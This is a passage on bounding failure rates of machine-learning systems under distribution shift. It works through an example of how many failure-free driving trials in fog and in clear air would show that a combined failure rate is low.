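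Finite tests can bound failure rates under shift for any condition that the tester can sample fairly, but each condition needs its own trials and an estimate of how often it will occur. Lohn similarly proposes setting acceptable failure rates for different distances from the training data. For example, if 2% of driving is in fog and the rest is in clear air, a tester might aim for failure rates below 1 in 10,000 in clear air and 1 in 200 in fog. Demonstrating both would take 29,956 failure-free trials in clear air and 598 in fog, which would give at least 90% confidence that the combined failure rate is below about 1 in 5,000. Fog would account for about half of the permitted failures.
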